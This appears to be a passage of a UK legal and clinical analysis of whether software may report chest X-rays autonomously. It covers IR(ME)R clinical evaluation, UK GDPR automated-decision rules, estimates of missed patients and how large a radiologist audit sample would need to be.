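The regulations require a person, not software, to carry out clinical evaluation. Regulation 12(9) requires a recorded evaluation without specifying who makes it, and the definition of clinical evaluation does not mention a person, but the surrounding provisions do. Clinical evaluation is on the list of "practical aspects" of an exposure, and an operator is "any person who is entitled" to carry those out. Regulation 10(3) allows the employer to allocate them to "one or more individuals". Software also cannot hold the responsibility that regulation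 10(4) gives the operator for each practical aspect, or complete the training that regulation 17 requires beforehand.

The 2024 amendments support the same conclusion. They count software that plays no part in the exposure itself as equipment only if it directly assists an operator in interpreting the result. A tool that reported alone would not assist an operator, so the rules on testing and inventories would not cover it. It also could not act as the operator, and Parliament is unlikely to have intended such a gap.

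The government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* states that software "cannot be used autonomously" for clinical evaluation. Only a court could settle whether the regulations prohibit autonomous use, but the enforcing authorities may refer to this guidance when deciding whether to act. The British Institute of Radiology's *Clinical evaluation* and the NHS advice to adopters both treat AI only as an aid. Breaches of the regulations can be criminal offences under health and safety law. An employer can plead that it took all reasonably practicable steps to comply, but it would struggle to show this if it had ignored published guidance.

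Oxipit argues that concerns about autonomous reporting seem to fade if a radiologist can sign off the generated report and there is a robust quality assurance process. Whether that is enough depends on what the radiologist does before signing. The Royal College of Radiologists allows a duty-holder to delegate a task to another competent individual, provided the duty-holder oversees or checks the work. Software is not an individual, so this provision does not cover it, and a radiologist who signs 200 normal reports without opening the images has not interpreted those images.

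The law requires only one clinical evaluation, so replacing the second breast screening reader would not breach it. The evaluator need not be a radiologist. In another of the College's examples, a trained intensive care doctor checks the position of a line on a chest X-ray and records the result. But a GP who receives only the words "normal chest X-ray" has not evaluated the image.

A department could also group the X-rays that software classifies as normal and have a reporter look through them quickly. This is lawful if the reporter reads each image, but boredom would weaken the check. If one X-ray in 1,000 is abnormal, the reporter will have passed hundreds of normal ones before reaching it. Airport security staff have the same problem, so some scanners insert fake images of weapons to keep them alert. Adding known abnormal X-rays to the batch would help keep the reporter alert and let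 the department measure how many the reporter catches.

IR(ME)R does not cover MRI or ultrasound, so it would not prevent software from reporting a prostate MRI without a clinician. Data protection law, however, covers every kind of scan.

### Automated decisions about patients

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's rules on automated decisions with new Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. They apply when an organisation makes a "significant decision" about a person with no meaningful human involvement. A decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, dates the change to 5 February 2026 and describes it as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards.

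For health data, however, most of the ban remains. Article 22B allows a significant automated decision that uses such data only if it meets one of two conditions. The first is that the decision rests entirely on data that the patient has explicitly consented to the organisation using. The second is that the decision is necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law, and there is also a substantial public interest in the processing. NHS bodies usually handle health data on a separate ground, the provision of care, which meets neither condition.

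The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026. It became the Information Commission on 30 September. ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a hospital algorithm that sorts incoming patients by urgency, and treats this as automated decision-making if no human is meaningfully involved. An imaging worklist is slightly different. Moving an X-ray back by a day is probably not significant if a reporter then reads it, but an extra month's delay for a patient with a suspicious cough could well be.

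A normal chest X-ray report that ends the search for cancer is almost certainly significant. The trust's best argument would be that the GP makes the real decision, since the GP knows the patient and can refer them despite the report. That argument looks weak because a GP who cannot see the image cannot correct the finding. The ICO warns that organisations may look for human involvement at the wrong point if they misidentify the decision.

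According to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making*, a reviewer under the ICO's draft guidance should understand the system, consider the relevant data and be able to change the outcome before it affects the person. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* adds that designing a system does not count as meaningful involvement. By the same reasoning, a named clinician who chooses the threshold is not meaningfully involved in each patient's decision. If a clinician checks 5% of the results, only those patients' decisions have human involvement, and only if the check happens before the report goes out.

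Article 22C requires safeguards even where Article 22B permits the decision. For a chest X-ray, the trust would have to tell the patient that software made the report, and let them comment on it, challenge it and have a person intervene. A sentence in the results letter and a simple way to request a radiologist's reading would meet much of this. If 2% of 4,000 patients asked, radiologists would read 80 X-rays.

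The guidance is still a draft. It will inform a statutory code, which Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) described as forthcoming in November. Ministers can also define what counts as meaningful human involvement through regulations under Article 22D, so this part of the law could change without another Act.

### Four missed patients a year

Suppose the law changed and a department that takes 10,000 chest X-rays a year let software report 40% of them as normal. If one in 1,000 of those 4,000 reports missed an important disease, four patients a year would be wrongly told their X-rays were normal.

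Reporters would miss patients too. Suppose 300 of the other 6,000 X-rays show something important. If reporters miss 6.5% of these, the share of critical findings missed in the first Danish study, they miss about 20 patients a year. That number isn't comparable with the four the software misses, because the software reports the easiest X-rays. The fair comparison is with what reporters would have found on the same 4,000. If they would have caught three of the four, autonomous reporting adds three missed patients a year.

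Autonomous reporting also saves about 100 hours, at 90 seconds an X-ray. If reporters used that time to read the remaining X-rays more carefully and cut their misses from 20 to 17, they would offset the three patients missed through autonomous reporting. Any further reduction would make autonomous reporting safer overall. If the trust used the hours to take on more work instead, nothing would offset those three misses unless shorter waits helped other patients. Advocates of autonomous reporting therefore need to show how the saved time is used, which accuracy studies on past X-rays cannot do.

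Software errors can also be harder to contain than human ones. If a software version overlooks nodules behind the heart, it does so at every hospital that uses it, whereas a tired reporter might miss a single nodule one evening.

Nobody in a UK department currently has the authority to accept this risk, because the employer cannot lawfully run the service. A CE mark concerns the product, so even with one, somebody would still have to decide whether four missed patients are acceptable in this hospital. The GP may not know that software wrote the report.

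If the rules changed, the trust's executive should accept the risk in writing, stating the expected number of missed patients and how the trust will use the time saved. The named clinician should propose the threshold and advise whether the estimate is believable. They should not be the only person to sign, because the benefit is partly financial and goes to the whole organisation.

### How many ruled-out X-rays to check

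A trust might promise to have a radiologist check 5% of the ruled-out X-rays, or 200 a year. The sample would detect a serious fault but could not confirm a miss rate of one in 1,000.

| True miss rate | Patients missed each year | Chance that 200 checks find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 18% |
| 1 in 200 | 20 | 63% |
| 1 in 50 | 80 | 98% |

In four years out of five, the sample would contain none of the expected misses. A trust could then truthfully report "no errors found" but would have learned very little. By the rule of three, radiologists would have to read about 3,000 ruled-out X-rays, nine months of this department's supply, without finding a miss to show that the miss rate is below one in 1,000. Several trusts would have to pool their results in a formal study before any of them used the software alone.

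Once a tool is in use, other checks find more misses for the same effort. The department can concentrate on X-rays that scored just below the threshold, where misses are most likely, and bring forward the random checks when the software or a scanner changes. It can also look up every patient who received an automated normal report and was diagnosed with lung cancer within two years. This finds serious misses that a small sample may not include, although too late to help those patients.

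The stop rule should allow for the errors the trust has already accepted. If the trust suspends the tool when 200 random checks contain two or more important misses, a tool that makes one such miss per 1,000 results would trigger the rule less than 2% of the time. A tool that makes one per 50 would trigger it about 91% of the time. A single miss should still prompt a radiologist to look at similar X-rays the same day, and the named clinician should suspend the tool at once if the disease was obvious on the image.
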